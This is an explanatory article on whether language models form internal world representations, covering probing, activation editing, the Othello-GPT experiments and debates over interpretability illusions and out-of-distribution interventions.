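# World representations inside language models, and whether they can be edited

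## What a world representation is, and how researchers read and change one

A language model is a neural network that learns by predicting the next item in a sequence. The sequence is usually text, though researchers also train such networks on the moves of a board game or the turns of a taxi. Each sequence comes from a situation, such as the position on the board, the street the taxi is on, or where the people in a story are. If researchers can work out that situation from the numbers inside the network with a simple calculation, the network contains a world representation. Researchers look for these representations to learn how language models produce their outputs, and edit them to test whether the outputs depend on them.

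Researchers have long disagreed about whether learning to predict the next item gives a model a world representation. Sceptics hold that the models store only surface statistics, which Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, describe as a long list of correlations with no causal model of the process behind the sequence. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe and reject the strictest version of this view, in which a language model is an enormous n-gram model that counts how often "dog" and "cat" each follow "The best pet is a" and predicts accordingly. *AGI Is Not Multimodal*, published in The Gradient, presents a milder version, in which the models learn "bags of heuristics", many separate rules of thumb that together predict well.

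Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, holds the opposite view. Melanie Mitchell, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, quotes him as calling text "a projection of the world". In his view, a network that predicts text well enough learns a compressed and usable representation of the world itself. Mitchell contrasts this with the view of the computer scientists Subbarao Kambhampati and Yann LeCun, who credit the models' success mostly to approximate retrieval from memorised training data. In a 2022 survey, language researchers split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense.

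As a toy example, a cart starts on square 1 of a five-square strip, facing right. "Step" moves it one square in the direction it faces, "turn" reverses it, and it never steps off the strip. A program writes long logs of these two words, choosing at random whenever both are possible, and a network trains on the logs alone. The network could predict some entries from surface statistics. For instance, a turn always follows four steps in a row. But after "step, turn, step" the cart is back on square 1, facing the end of the strip, and has to turn after a single step. To cover such cases with memorised patterns, the network would need longer and longer patterns as the logs grow, whereas tracking the cart's square and direction works for logs of any length.

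Both methods can score well on familiar logs, so accuracy on those logs does not show which one a model uses. Their results differ on unfamiliar logs, which is why Quanta Magazine gives robustness as the reason to prefer one coherent model to a collection of heuristics. The training objective does not show which method a model uses either. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) argues that being trained on strings does not imply capturing only string statistics. Networks of this type can in principle implement rich generative systems, and whether they do is an empirical question. The answer may also vary by task within one model. Beckmann and Queloz point to evidence that memorised fragments, n-gram counts and shallow heuristics exist alongside more structured mechanisms. They recommend asking which mechanism does a given job, which requires looking inside the model.

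### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or, for the cart, the entries "step" and "turn". It gives each token position a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred or several thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer does two things, which Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, write as two additions:

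x_mid = x + (sum of the attention heads' outputs)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

The attention heads bring in information from earlier positions. The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a small network that works on one position at a time. Every layer adds its output to the same running vector, which researchers call the residual stream. An early layer's output remains available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. After the last layer, the network converts the vector into a score for every possible next token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

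Training adjusts the network's weights, its permanent parameters, to raise the probability of the token that came next. Activations are the numbers the network computes afresh for each input. Nobody gives the network the cart's square, so if it represents the square at all, it learned to do so because that helped with prediction. Researchers look for this representation in the activations.

### A definition of a world model

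Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, had seen heated conversations in which it was unclear what people were arguing about, and they proposed a definition that experiments can test. Let W be the world, here the cart on its strip. An observation function α turns the world into the input X, here the log. The network is a function f from X to an output Y. Now cut the network at some middle layer and call the activations there Z. The network becomes two functions in succession:

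f = f₂ ∘ f₁, where f₁ takes X to Z and f₂ takes Z to Y.

The layer Z contains a world model M if there are two functions, φ₁ from the world to M and g from the activations to M, such that

φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α.

Two ways of getting from the world to M give the same result. The first, φ₁, is to look at the cart and note its square and the direction it faces. The second is to run the first part of the network on the log and apply g to the activations.

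Both φ₁ and g must belong to classes of simple functions that the researcher fixes beforehand. For g, researchers usually choose linear functions (weighted sums). Without this restriction, every network would qualify as having a world model, since one could pick any g and call its output the model. In practice the equation holds only approximately. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg accept this, and add that such a network may be combining a world model with assorted heuristics.

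The bare definition admits uninteresting cases, so they add conditions to exclude these. A world model is "learned" if no equally simple function computes M directly from the input. If the logs had contained "step to square 3", the square would be present in the input, and finding it in a middle layer would show only that the network had kept it. With the logs as described, no weighted sum of the tokens gives the square, because each turn reverses the effect of the steps after it.

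This condition excludes more than one might expect. Counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear model of some facts about the world, which raises an objection to claims about the maps found in language models. Dynamical systems are another example. Floris Takens proved that a series of single measurements from a system with n dimensions typically contains a smooth copy of the whole system. Grouping the measurements into windows of 2n + 1 is enough to obtain that copy. A network that receives such a series may therefore appear to have reconstructed a hidden state that its input already contained.

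A world model is "emergent" if no simple function reads M from the output. In this task, the model outputs two probabilities, for "step" and "turn", which show at most whether the cart faces the end of the strip. If the task were instead to name the cart's square, the last layers would have to contain the square, so finding it there would not be a discovery. "Emergent" here does not refer to abilities that appear suddenly during training.

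Neither condition guarantees that the network uses M. The layer Z might have two parts, with the square represented in one while f₂ draws only on the other. A world model is therefore "causal" only if it helps to determine the output. In the complete form there is a function φ₂ with φ₂ ∘ g = f₂, so that M alone fixes everything the network outputs. This is rarely realistic. If the program that writes the logs had habits, such as turning more often late in a log, the square and facing would no longer fix the probabilities, though they would still fix whether a step is possible. The weaker form covers this case. It picks out one aspect A of the output by a function h, and requires that M determine that aspect:

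h ∘ f₂ = φ₂ ∘ g.

The aspect has to vary from input to input, or the condition would be empty. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg illustrate the condition with a 2017 network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the review was favourable. The network wrote negative text when the researchers held that neuron at zero and positive text when they held it at one. The neuron controls the sentiment but leaves most of the choice of characters open.

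Li, Viégas and Wattenberg expect general-purpose language models to have at best "local" world models, which hold for some kinds of input and not others. Philosophers have also proposed that a system must use information in order to represent it. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's version, in which activations represent something only if the system uses the information for the task. Harding further requires that the system be able to misrepresent. The paper leaves out this second requirement, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves.

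### Reading the state with a probe

In an experiment a probe plays the part of g. The researcher runs the model on many logs, saves the activations at a chosen layer, labels each with the cart's true square, and trains a small classifier on them. Logs that the probe has not seen then serve as the test. A linear probe has the form

p(x) = softmax(Wx + b),

where x is the activation vector, W holds one row of weights for each square, and b is a set of constants. For a quantity such as distance or time, the researcher drops the softmax and reads off the number. A nonlinear probe has a hidden layer in between:

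p(x) = softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂x)),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If the linear probe works, each square corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far the vector extends along it. One can also find a direction without training anything. For the cart's facing, take the average activation over logs that leave it facing left and subtract the average over logs that leave it facing right. This is the difference-in-means direction.

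High accuracy does not establish that the model represents the square, because the probe may have learned the rules of the cart and worked out the square itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that as long as the activations preserve the whole input, a large enough probe with enough examples can learn any task from them. They invented control tasks to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They tested probes for part of speech, with 45 possible tags, on ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same at each occurrence. Linguistic knowledge doesn't help predict random tags, so a probe can succeed only by memorising the tag for each word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

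| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same, with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probes are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the large nonlinear one does almost as well on random tags, so its score is weak evidence about ELMo. The most popular way to restrain a probe was dropout, which randomly disables parts of it during training, but this did not improve selectivity. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units improved it and barely reduced accuracy. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but more selective on the second (31.4 against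 26.0).

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel and colleagues (2020) argue that control tasks are an odd measure of a probe's complexity, because a look-up of each word's tag, with no learned parameters, nearly solves them. The experiments in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) undermine the assumption that control accuracy reflects the probe alone. When the probes worked on an untrained network, their accuracy on random labels dropped substantially, so the representation matters too. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, adds that control tasks suit properties of single words and do not extend easily to whole sentences. They would be similarly hard to apply to the cart, whose square depends on the entire log.

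Researchers also disagree about how large a probe should be. Pimentel and colleagues favour the most complex probe available, since it gives the best estimate of how much information the activations hold. Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed scoring accuracy and complexity together, by the length of the code needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. This score reflects how easily the information can be extracted, which matters for claims about world models because the definition requires g to be simple. Another reason for caution with complex mappings is a result by Sutter and colleagues, cited in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), that a sufficiently complex mapping can match even a randomly initialised network to an arbitrary causal model.

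Even a small probe can give misleading results if the answer is easy to work out from the input. In short logs with few turns, counting the steps already gives a fair guess at the square. To check for this, researchers usually train the same probe on an untrained network with the same architecture and random weights. This network has learned nothing, but it passes on a scrambled version of its input, and Belinkov reports that probes recover a good deal of information from it. The useful measure is therefore the difference between the probe's results on the trained and untrained networks. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suggest essentially this comparison as a test of whether a model is "learned" when the input and the layer differ too much in size to compare directly.

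These checks leave open whether the network uses what the probe finds. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough instruments, someone could work out the word from the ripples, but the pond does not represent the word. Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues trained models on data in which a certain property never varied, so it could not help with the task, and found that probes could still learn to predict it from the activations. A poor probe result is also inconclusive, because the information may be present in a form that the probe cannot extract.

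### Changing the activations

To test for use, researchers intervene. They stop the computation at some layer, replace the activation vector x with an altered vector x′, and let the remaining layers continue from there. One method removes information. If w is the direction that a linear probe has found, then

x′ = x − (x·w / ‖w‖²) w

deletes the part of x that lies along w. If the model then performs worse, it probably relied on that information, provided the deletion did not damage something else on the way. If performance holds up, the model may simply have a second copy. Belinkov describes conflicting results from early interventions. When Yanai Elazar and colleagues removed grammatical properties from a language model in this way, properties that were easy to read often turned out to matter little for its predictions. Mario Giulianelli and colleagues had used a probe to adjust activations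 rather than to delete from them, and their model improved on sentences that test whether verbs agree with their subjects.

Replacing a represented state with a different one is a more precise test than deleting it, because researchers can predict a particular new output. Deletion shows at most that something is missing. For example, the log "step, step, turn, step" leaves the cart on square 2, facing left, so either "step" or "turn" can come next. Suppose a researcher changes the activations to represent square 1 instead of square 2. A step would now take the cart off the strip, so a network that uses the represented square should predict only "turn".

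There are several ways to make such an edit. The researcher can run the model on another log that ends on square 1, and copy across the part of the activations that the probe reads. Nanda and colleagues, working on a transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello, add a direction:

x′ = x + αd,

where d points towards the desired state and α sets the strength. A nonlinear probe does not supply one fixed direction of this kind. For that case Li, Hopkins and colleagues, who built the Othello model, use the probe's gradient. If L measures the mismatch between the probe's reading p(x) and the desired state B′, they repeatedly take a small step that reduces it:

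x′ = x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x.

In a transformer, a single edit may be partly undone because later layers keep collecting information from earlier token positions, where the activations still reflect the original state. Li, Hopkins and colleagues therefore repeat the edit at the last position in successive layers. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg compare the residual stream to scratch paper that many layers write on and read from. On this view, researchers may be able to read the state from one layer but need to edit several to control it.

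Scoring an edit requires a baseline, because some edits don't change which outputs are correct. If the researcher had moved the cart from square 2 to square 3, both tokens would have been possible before and after, so a network that ignored the edit would have scored perfectly. The baseline, called the null intervention, is the number of errors in the unedited model's output when it is scored against the edited world. An edit has worked only to the extent that it brings the errors below that number. Failures are harder to interpret, because a strong push can move the activations out of distribution, to values that never occurred in training, and the output may then be wrong even though the researcher found the right direction.

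Moving the cart to square 1 is a state edit, which changes the situation but not the rules. A rule edit keeps the situation and changes what can happen next. For example, it might lengthen the strip to six squares, so that a cart on square 5 facing right can step again. A probe for the cart's square doesn't obviously help with this, because it doesn't show how the network computes which moves are allowed. The researcher has to find that computation to change the rule.

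The two kinds of edit can have the same effect at first. Moving the cart back from square 5 to square 4 allows another step to the right, just as lengthening the strip does, so a researcher who checks only the next token cannot distinguish the edits. After that step, both carts are at the right-hand end and must turn. They differ only on the way back, if the researcher keeps the edit in force. The cart on the longer strip then takes five steps to reach square 1, and the other takes four.

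An edit to activations lasts only for the run in which it is made, while a weight edit changes the model's parameters, either directly or by further training, and so affects every later input that depends on them. A weight edit can change a rule, such as the length of the strip in all logs, or a standing fact, such as the square where the cart starts. It may also alter computations that the researcher meant to leave alone, because they may use the same weights.

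### The simulator of reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to act by trial and reward, "world model" usually means instead a model of how actions change the state of the environment. *From Tokens to States* (2026) defines it formally as a set of states S, a set of actions A, a starting distribution ρ₀, and a transition function T that takes a state and an action and returns the probabilities of the next state. For example, given "square 2, facing left" and the action "step", T returns "square 1, facing left". An agent can try out a plan before it moves by applying T repeatedly. The designers supply the world model or train it for this purpose, so they know where it is.

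Li, Viégas and Wattenberg set a different and less demanding requirement. The network must represent the current state in a form that g can read, and they leave the effects of actions to future work. A network could meet this standard without being able to simulate future states, and one that predicts next states accurately need not contain a readable M.

*From Tokens to States* also fits every language model into the reinforcement-learning scheme. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. This is formally correct, but it doesn't help settle whether language models learn more than surface statistics, because the state is only the text, not the situation it describes, and an n-gram counter fits the scheme equally well. Other researchers use language models as simulators in a fuller sense. *World Models* (2026) describes Reasoning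 via Planning, a framework in which one language model both predicts how a state will change and chooses actions, while a search procedure explores the alternatives. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) distinguishes such simulators from the implicit world modelling that may arise from next-token prediction.

Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, arranges the possibilities on a scale, and Mitchell recounts it using the solar system as the example. The lowest level is a look-up table of memorised answers. The next is a map, which shows where things are, followed by an orrery, a mechanical model whose planets move when someone turns a crank. The highest is a simulator, which can also predict what would happen if the Sun were heavier. For the cart, a map is the strip with the current square marked on it, and an orrery updates the mark with each "step" and "turn".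 Working out what a sixth square would change requires a simulator. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg place their definition at the level of the map.

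## How a model trained on Othello moves represents the board, and what happens when it is edited

In 2022, Li and colleagues trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the board game Othello and searched its activations for a representation of the board position. Othello suits this purpose because its rules are short, a simple program can work out the position after any list of moves, and there are too many possible games for the model to memorise. Several groups have since probed and edited Othello-GPT or trained their own versions of it.

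Two players, black and white, take turns on a board of eight rows (A to H) and eight columns (1 to 8). Black starts with discs on D4 and E5, white starts with discs on D5 and E4, and black moves first. On each turn, a player places a disc on an empty square and must trap one or more opposing discs in an unbroken line, horizontal, vertical or diagonal, between the new disc and another of the player's own colour. The trapped discs change to the player's colour. A player who cannot trap anything passes, and the game ends when neither player can move. Since a disc may change colour many times in a game, the list of moves shows which squares are occupied but not who holds them.

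The model receives only the list of squares played. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre, and nothing in the input indicates that there is a board, that C4 is next to B4, or that there are two players. It has 8 layers with 8 attention heads each, and its residual stream is 512 numbers wide. Li and colleagues trained the main version on 20 million games of random legal moves played by a program. These games contain no strategy, so the model could learn only which moves are legal. They trained a second version on championship games, from a collection of about 140,000.

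On games outside its training data, the main version's most probable next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained a new model on 20 million games that never began with C5, one of Black's four possible opening moves. This removed a quarter of the game tree, yet the model's error rate was only 0.02%. Some positions from the missing quarter can also arise from other openings, but the model's input is only the sequence of moves, and those sequences were not in its training data.

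### Reading the board from the activations

To find out whether the model represents the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. A probe that always output "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20.4% of squares at every layer, only slightly better than the 26.7% on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer were wrong on only 1.7% of squares at the seventh layer, compared with about a quarter on the untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board nonlinearly.

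Nanda and colleagues showed in 2023 that a linear probe also works if it classifies discs as "mine" (belonging to the player about to move) or "yours" (belonging to the opponent) instead of black or white. These probes reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with 61.8% for always guessing the most common state of each square at each point in the game. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found the same pattern in a model they trained themselves. The table gives accuracy in per cent at five of the eight layers.

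| Probe | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 5 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear, black or white (Li and colleagues) | 88.7 | 95.2 | 97.6 | 98.3 | 95.4 |
| Linear, black or white (Hazineh and colleagues) | 75.7 | 75.7 | 75.6 | 74.9 | 74.9 |
| Linear, mine or yours (Hazineh and colleagues) | 90.8 | 97.1 | 99.1 | 99.5 | 99.5 |

A little algebra explains the difference. For a given disc, let m be +1 if it belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. With black as +1 and white as −1, the disc's colour is

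c = t × m.

Suppose the activations contain t and m along separate directions. A linear probe can then read m directly, but it cannot read the colour, because the colour is the product of t and m and no weighted sum of the two equals their product. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product. Linear probes reach 75% on colours, which is roughly what a probe would score if it identified every empty square and guessed the rest at random. Li and colleagues point out that whether a square is empty is a linear function of the moves. That part of the board therefore does not count as "learned" under the definition in the previous section.

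Coding discs as mine or yours also suits the task, because whether a move is legal depends only on which discs belong to the player making it. The same rule therefore works for both colours. Nanda and colleagues take the episode as a warning against assuming that a model uses human categories. The nonlinear probe read the board correctly, but it led researchers to a wrong conclusion about how the model represents it.

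### Flipping a disc

Here is an edit worked by hand. Black opens with C5, which traps the white disc on D5 against E5 and turns it black. White is now to move, and the middle of the board looks like this:

| | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **B** | | | | |
| **C** | | | black | |
| **D** | | black | black | |
| **E** | | white | black | |
| **F** | | | | |

White can legally play C4 (trapping D4), C6 (trapping D5) or E6 (trapping E5). In each case, the white disc on E4 is the other end of the line.

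Suppose a researcher changes the model's representation of D5 from black to white. C6 becomes illegal, because the disc next to it on the diagonal is now white and there is nothing to trap. The new white disc makes three other moves legal: B5 traps C5, D3 traps D4, and F5 traps E5. C4 and E6 stay legal, so the list of legal moves changes from C4, C6 and E6 to B5, C4, D3, E6 and F5. This board could never occur in a real game, because black's move to C5 would have trapped nothing.

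Li and colleagues make such an edit with the gradient method from the previous section. They adjust the activation vector at the last token position until the nonlinear probe's output matches the edited board. Then they let the model compute the next layer and repeat the adjustment there, continuing through the last layer. The same vector encodes all 64 squares, so the adjustment might also flip other discs. Li and colleagues added a penalty for this, but it did not clearly help.

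Nanda and colleagues replaced the gradient steps with vector addition. Their linear probe supplies three directions for each square, for "mine", "yours" and "empty". In the example, white is about to move, so changing D5 from black to white means changing it from "yours" to "mine". To do this, they added a multiple of the "mine" direction for D5 to the residual stream at each layer. Adding the "empty" direction instead removes the disc from the represented board, a change that never happens in a game of Othello.

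Both groups score an edit by counting errors. If the edited board has N legal moves, they take the model's N most probable moves and count the illegal ones among them (false positives) and the legal ones missing from them (false negatives). In the example N is 5. An unedited model that played perfectly would rank C4, C6 and E6 highest and fill the last two places with moves to which it gives almost no probability. One of the first three is illegal on the edited board, so if the last two are also illegal, there are three false positives and three false negatives. The null intervention, which leaves the model unedited, therefore scores six errors, while a perfect edit scores zero.

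| Edit | Errors after the edit | Errors without it |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, boards that can occur in play | 0.12 | 2.68 |
| Gradient, boards that cannot | 0.06 | 2.59 |
| Vector addition, disc flipped | 0.10 | 2.72 |
| Vector addition, disc removed | 0.02 | 2.73 |

Each figure is an average over 1,000 test cases. Since both lists contain N moves, every wrong move counts twice, once as a false positive and once for the legal move it displaced. An average of 0.12 therefore means that at least 94% of the edits produced exactly the right set of moves. The edits also succeeded on impossible boards, which memorisation cannot explain because those positions never occur.

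Li and colleagues also used their edits to make latent saliency maps, which explain individual predictions. They chose a move, edited each square of the board in turn, and recorded how much the probability of that move fell. They then coloured the board by these amounts to show which squares the prediction depended on. In the model trained on random games, the important squares were almost always the ones that made the move legal. In the model trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect, since those players were trying to win.

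The maps show only which single-disc changes would make a move illegal, so they can miss discs that help make it legal. If a move traps two discs in a row, flipping the farther one leaves a shorter trap and the move stays legal, so only the nearer of the two appears important. If a move traps discs along two different lines, breaking one line leaves the move legal through the other, so neither line appears to matter.

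### Why researchers edit several layers

Li and colleagues describe a case in which later layers undid an edit. They flipped the disc on C4 after the fifth layer, and the probe showed the new colour. After the sixth layer, the probe showed the original colour again, presumably because of information from the unedited earlier token positions. When the researchers repeated the edit at the following layers, the change persisted.

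Edits worked best when they began at the fourth layer and covered the remaining five. The earliest layers do not yet represent the board reliably, so changing them risks damaging other things. When the edits covered only the last layers, the probe again showed the new board, but the model had too few layers left to work out new moves from it.

Nanda and colleagues also had to edit several layers when they used vector addition, and they suggested two possible reasons. Later layers may still use information that early layers wrote into the residual stream. Alternatively, later components may compensate for the edit, as they do for damage to earlier components in some language models.

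Hazineh and colleagues edited one layer at a time to find out which layers matter. They took a game with two possible continuations, gave the model one of them, and changed the activations to represent the board that the other would have produced. They then compared the model's scores for all next moves with the scores it gives when it receives the other continuation. Edits in the middle layers brought the two sets of scores much closer together, while edits in the last two layers had almost no effect. Linear probes are most accurate in the last layers, so choosing a layer by probe accuracy alone would have meant picking one where the edit fails.

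This need not conflict with the finding that one layer is not enough, because the two experiments measure different things. Hazineh and colleagues measured the overall similarity of the scores, which can rise a good deal while the list of most probable moves still contains mistakes. In *Probing Emergent World Representations in Transformer Networks*, a longer account of the project, Chiu, Hazineh and Zhang suspected that Li and colleagues needed repeated edits only because they had coded discs as black and white. Nanda and colleagues' results count against this, because they coded discs as mine and yours and still had to edit several layers.

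Hazineh and colleagues also trained smaller models. One with a single layer and a single attention head played legal moves about 95% of the time, and a linear probe could read much of the board from it, but editing the board representation did not change its moves as expected. A model with four layers and one head responded to edits much as the eight-layer model did. Hazineh and colleagues conclude that the one-layer model represents the board without using it. The experiment cannot fully establish this, because a one-layer model can only be probed after its last layer, where edits fail in deep models too. Chiu and colleagues give this as the likely reason the edits failed.

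### Squares and colours as separate parts

A linear probe for the whole board has 192 directions, three for each of the 64 squares. It does not specify how they are related, so "mine on D5" has no defined connection to "mine on D6" or "yours on D5". In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) asked whether these directions share parts. They used the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky's 1990 idea that a structure consists of roles and the things that fill them. In Othello, the squares are the roles, and the fillers are "mine", "yours" and "empty", which Lee and colleagues call colours.

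Their probe learns one vector r for each square and one vector f for each colour. It also learns a linear map that turns the activations h into a matrix B, which records which colour goes with which square. The score for colour c on square s is

score(s, c) = rₛᵀ B f_c, with B = M(h).

In this scheme, all 64 squares share the same vector for "mine". With 52 numbers for each square vector and 2 for each colour vector, the probe reached 99% accuracy using 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the ordinary linear probe. When Lee and colleagues shrank the linear probe to a similar size using truncated singular value decomposition, a standard method that ignores squares and colours, its accuracy fell to 85%, so compression alone does not explain the result. Another version, which splits each square vector into a row part and a column part, was also nearly perfectly accurate.

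The square vectors reflect the layout of the board, which nobody had given to the model. About 60% of the vectors nearest to a square's vector belong to its neighbours on the board. The distance between two squares in rows and columns explains 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors are. Some of this comes from Othello positions themselves, since neighbouring squares tend to hold related discs. To measure that part, Lee and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on real positions encoded with random vectors instead of the model's activations. Distance then explained 24% of the variation, and only 3% on boards with randomly coloured squares.

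To flip D5 with this probe, one swaps the colour vector attached to that square. The change in the matrix is

ΔB = r_D5 (f_mine − f_yours)ᵀ,

and the pseudo-inverse of the map M converts it into a vector to add to the activations. Edits to several squares combine by adding up their changes. Lee and colleagues tested single and combined edits on 1,000 positions, applying them at every layer, and the error counts were close to zero in all cases. They did try many combinations of edit strengths for each position, which makes success easier than with one fixed strength.

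Ordinary linear directions did as well as the factorised ones in the same test, for both single and combined edits. The edits therefore show that the factorised directions work, but not that the model stores squares and colours separately. Lee and colleagues claim only that the known directions can be broken down into shared parts, and leave open how those parts relate to the model's computation.

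### From a working edit to a claim about the model

Researchers often infer from such experiments that the model uses the representation they edited. Millière and Buckner, for example, conclude from the vector edits that the linearly represented board "causally determines the model's outputs". This inference can be wrong, since work on other networks shows that an edit may produce the expected output through a mechanism the model does not normally use.

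Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network small enough to check by hand. It takes a number x, computes three hidden values (x, 0, x), and outputs

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x.

The input reaches the output through h₃. The value h₁ is called disconnected because it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The value h₂ is called dormant because it would affect the output but is always zero.

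Suppose the network runs on x = 1, which gives (1, 0, 1), and a researcher wants it to behave as if x were 5, which gives (5, 0, 5). Copying h₃ from the second run works, as it should. The researcher might instead copy the component along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, which differs between the runs only because h₁ differs. This adds 2 to both h₁ and h₂, giving (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The edit produces the desired output without changing h₃, the only value that normally carries x to the output. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

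Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. If a sentence says that Mary and John went to a store and breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model should continue with "Mary". They searched one MLP layer for a direction that carried the order of the two names. Editing along the direction they found reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that has no effect on later layers, the reduction fell to 13.5%. Replacing the activations of the entire MLP layer slightly strengthened the preference for the correct name, so the layer probably wasn't carrying the name order before the edit.

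A direction in the residual stream passed the same checks. Its effect was 140.7%, enough to reverse the preference in most cases, and was still 127.5% after removing the part of the direction that the relevant attention heads cannot read. Makelov and colleagues give reasons why the residual stream is less prone to the illusion. They found no part of it that goes unused by all later components, and every update at a token position passes through it, so an earlier component cannot bypass the edit at that position.

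The Othello edits also act on the residual stream. Their directions come from probes trained to read the board, whereas the misleading direction in GPT-2 came from a search for whatever changed the output. A probe is unlikely to pick up a dormant direction, because the activations it is trained on do not vary along it. This form of the objection is therefore weaker against Othello-GPT than against edits optimised for their effect.

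Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and the test behind it. In the three-value network, h₃ also fails the test, though everyone agrees it is the right direction. Part of h₃ lies in a combination of h₂ and h₃ that cancels out in the output. With that part removed, as the test requires, the edit from 1 to 5 produces an output of only 1.8. Wu and colleagues also find the GPT-2 evidence weak because the misleading edit changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, which they would count as finding nothing.

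Makelov and colleagues had anticipated the second point. Several components contribute to the choice of name, so a single one that removes nearly half the preference is important even if it rarely changes the answer. They also concede that the labels in the small network are somewhat arbitrary, because rotating the three hidden values puts the misleading direction in the role of h₃. In a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix the activations of different components. The dispute therefore depends partly on whether an explanation of what a network computes should give special status to its division into components. Wu and colleagues regard a newly activated route as a genuine fact about the network, but the network may not use that route to produce its ordinary outputs.

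Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, warn more broadly that edits often push activations out of distribution. Suppose the natural activations fill a circle of radius r. Combining the horizontal coordinate of the rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of the topmost point gives a point r√2 from the centre, outside the circle. For each of three common kinds of edit in real models, they found that edited activations differed from natural ones more than natural ones differed from each other.

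This can be harmless, for instance if later layers ignore the difference. Grant and colleagues also construct a case where it misleads. A small network has to distinguish class A from class B, and each class produces two possible activation vectors:

- A: (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0)
- B: (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1)

The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first B vector gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network outputs A. This output comes entirely from one unit in the next layer, which computes ReLU(a + b − c − d) from the vector's four numbers. The unit gives 0.5 for the edited vector but zero for all four natural vectors, so the changed output does not confirm that the direction represents the class.

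Moving the edited vector to the nearest point between the two natural A vectors deactivates the unit, and the network no longer answers A. Grant and colleagues take this as confirmation that the edit worked only by leaving the natural range. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because that point is the average of the two A vectors, and this network does not classify the average as A either. The original edit is still a clear example of one that succeeds through a part of the network that no natural input activates.

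Such an edit can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the example, the edited network answers A until another input crosses a threshold, then switches to a third class earlier than an unedited network would. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers report how far their edits move the activations and test the edits in varied contexts. They also add a penalty that pulls edited activations towards the average of natural ones with the desired properties. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, this reduced the divergence from natural activations without making the edits less accurate. The penalty lowers the risk of hidden routes but does not eliminate it, and Grant and colleagues have no general method for telling harmful divergence from harmless divergence.

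The remedy would be hard to apply to the impossible Othello boards, because no game produces natural activations for them. Li and colleagues included these boards as an especially strict test, but edits to them are also the most likely to push activations outside the natural range. Still, the hidden routes in the small examples only had to change a single answer. In the position worked out above, an edit has to remove C6, add B5, D3 and F5, and leave C4 and E6 alone, and the experiments required comparable precision on a thousand boards. An accidental route is unlikely to follow the rules of Othello so closely, so the edits are good evidence that the layers which choose the next move can use these directions to determine the state of the board. However, the error counts cover only the next move.

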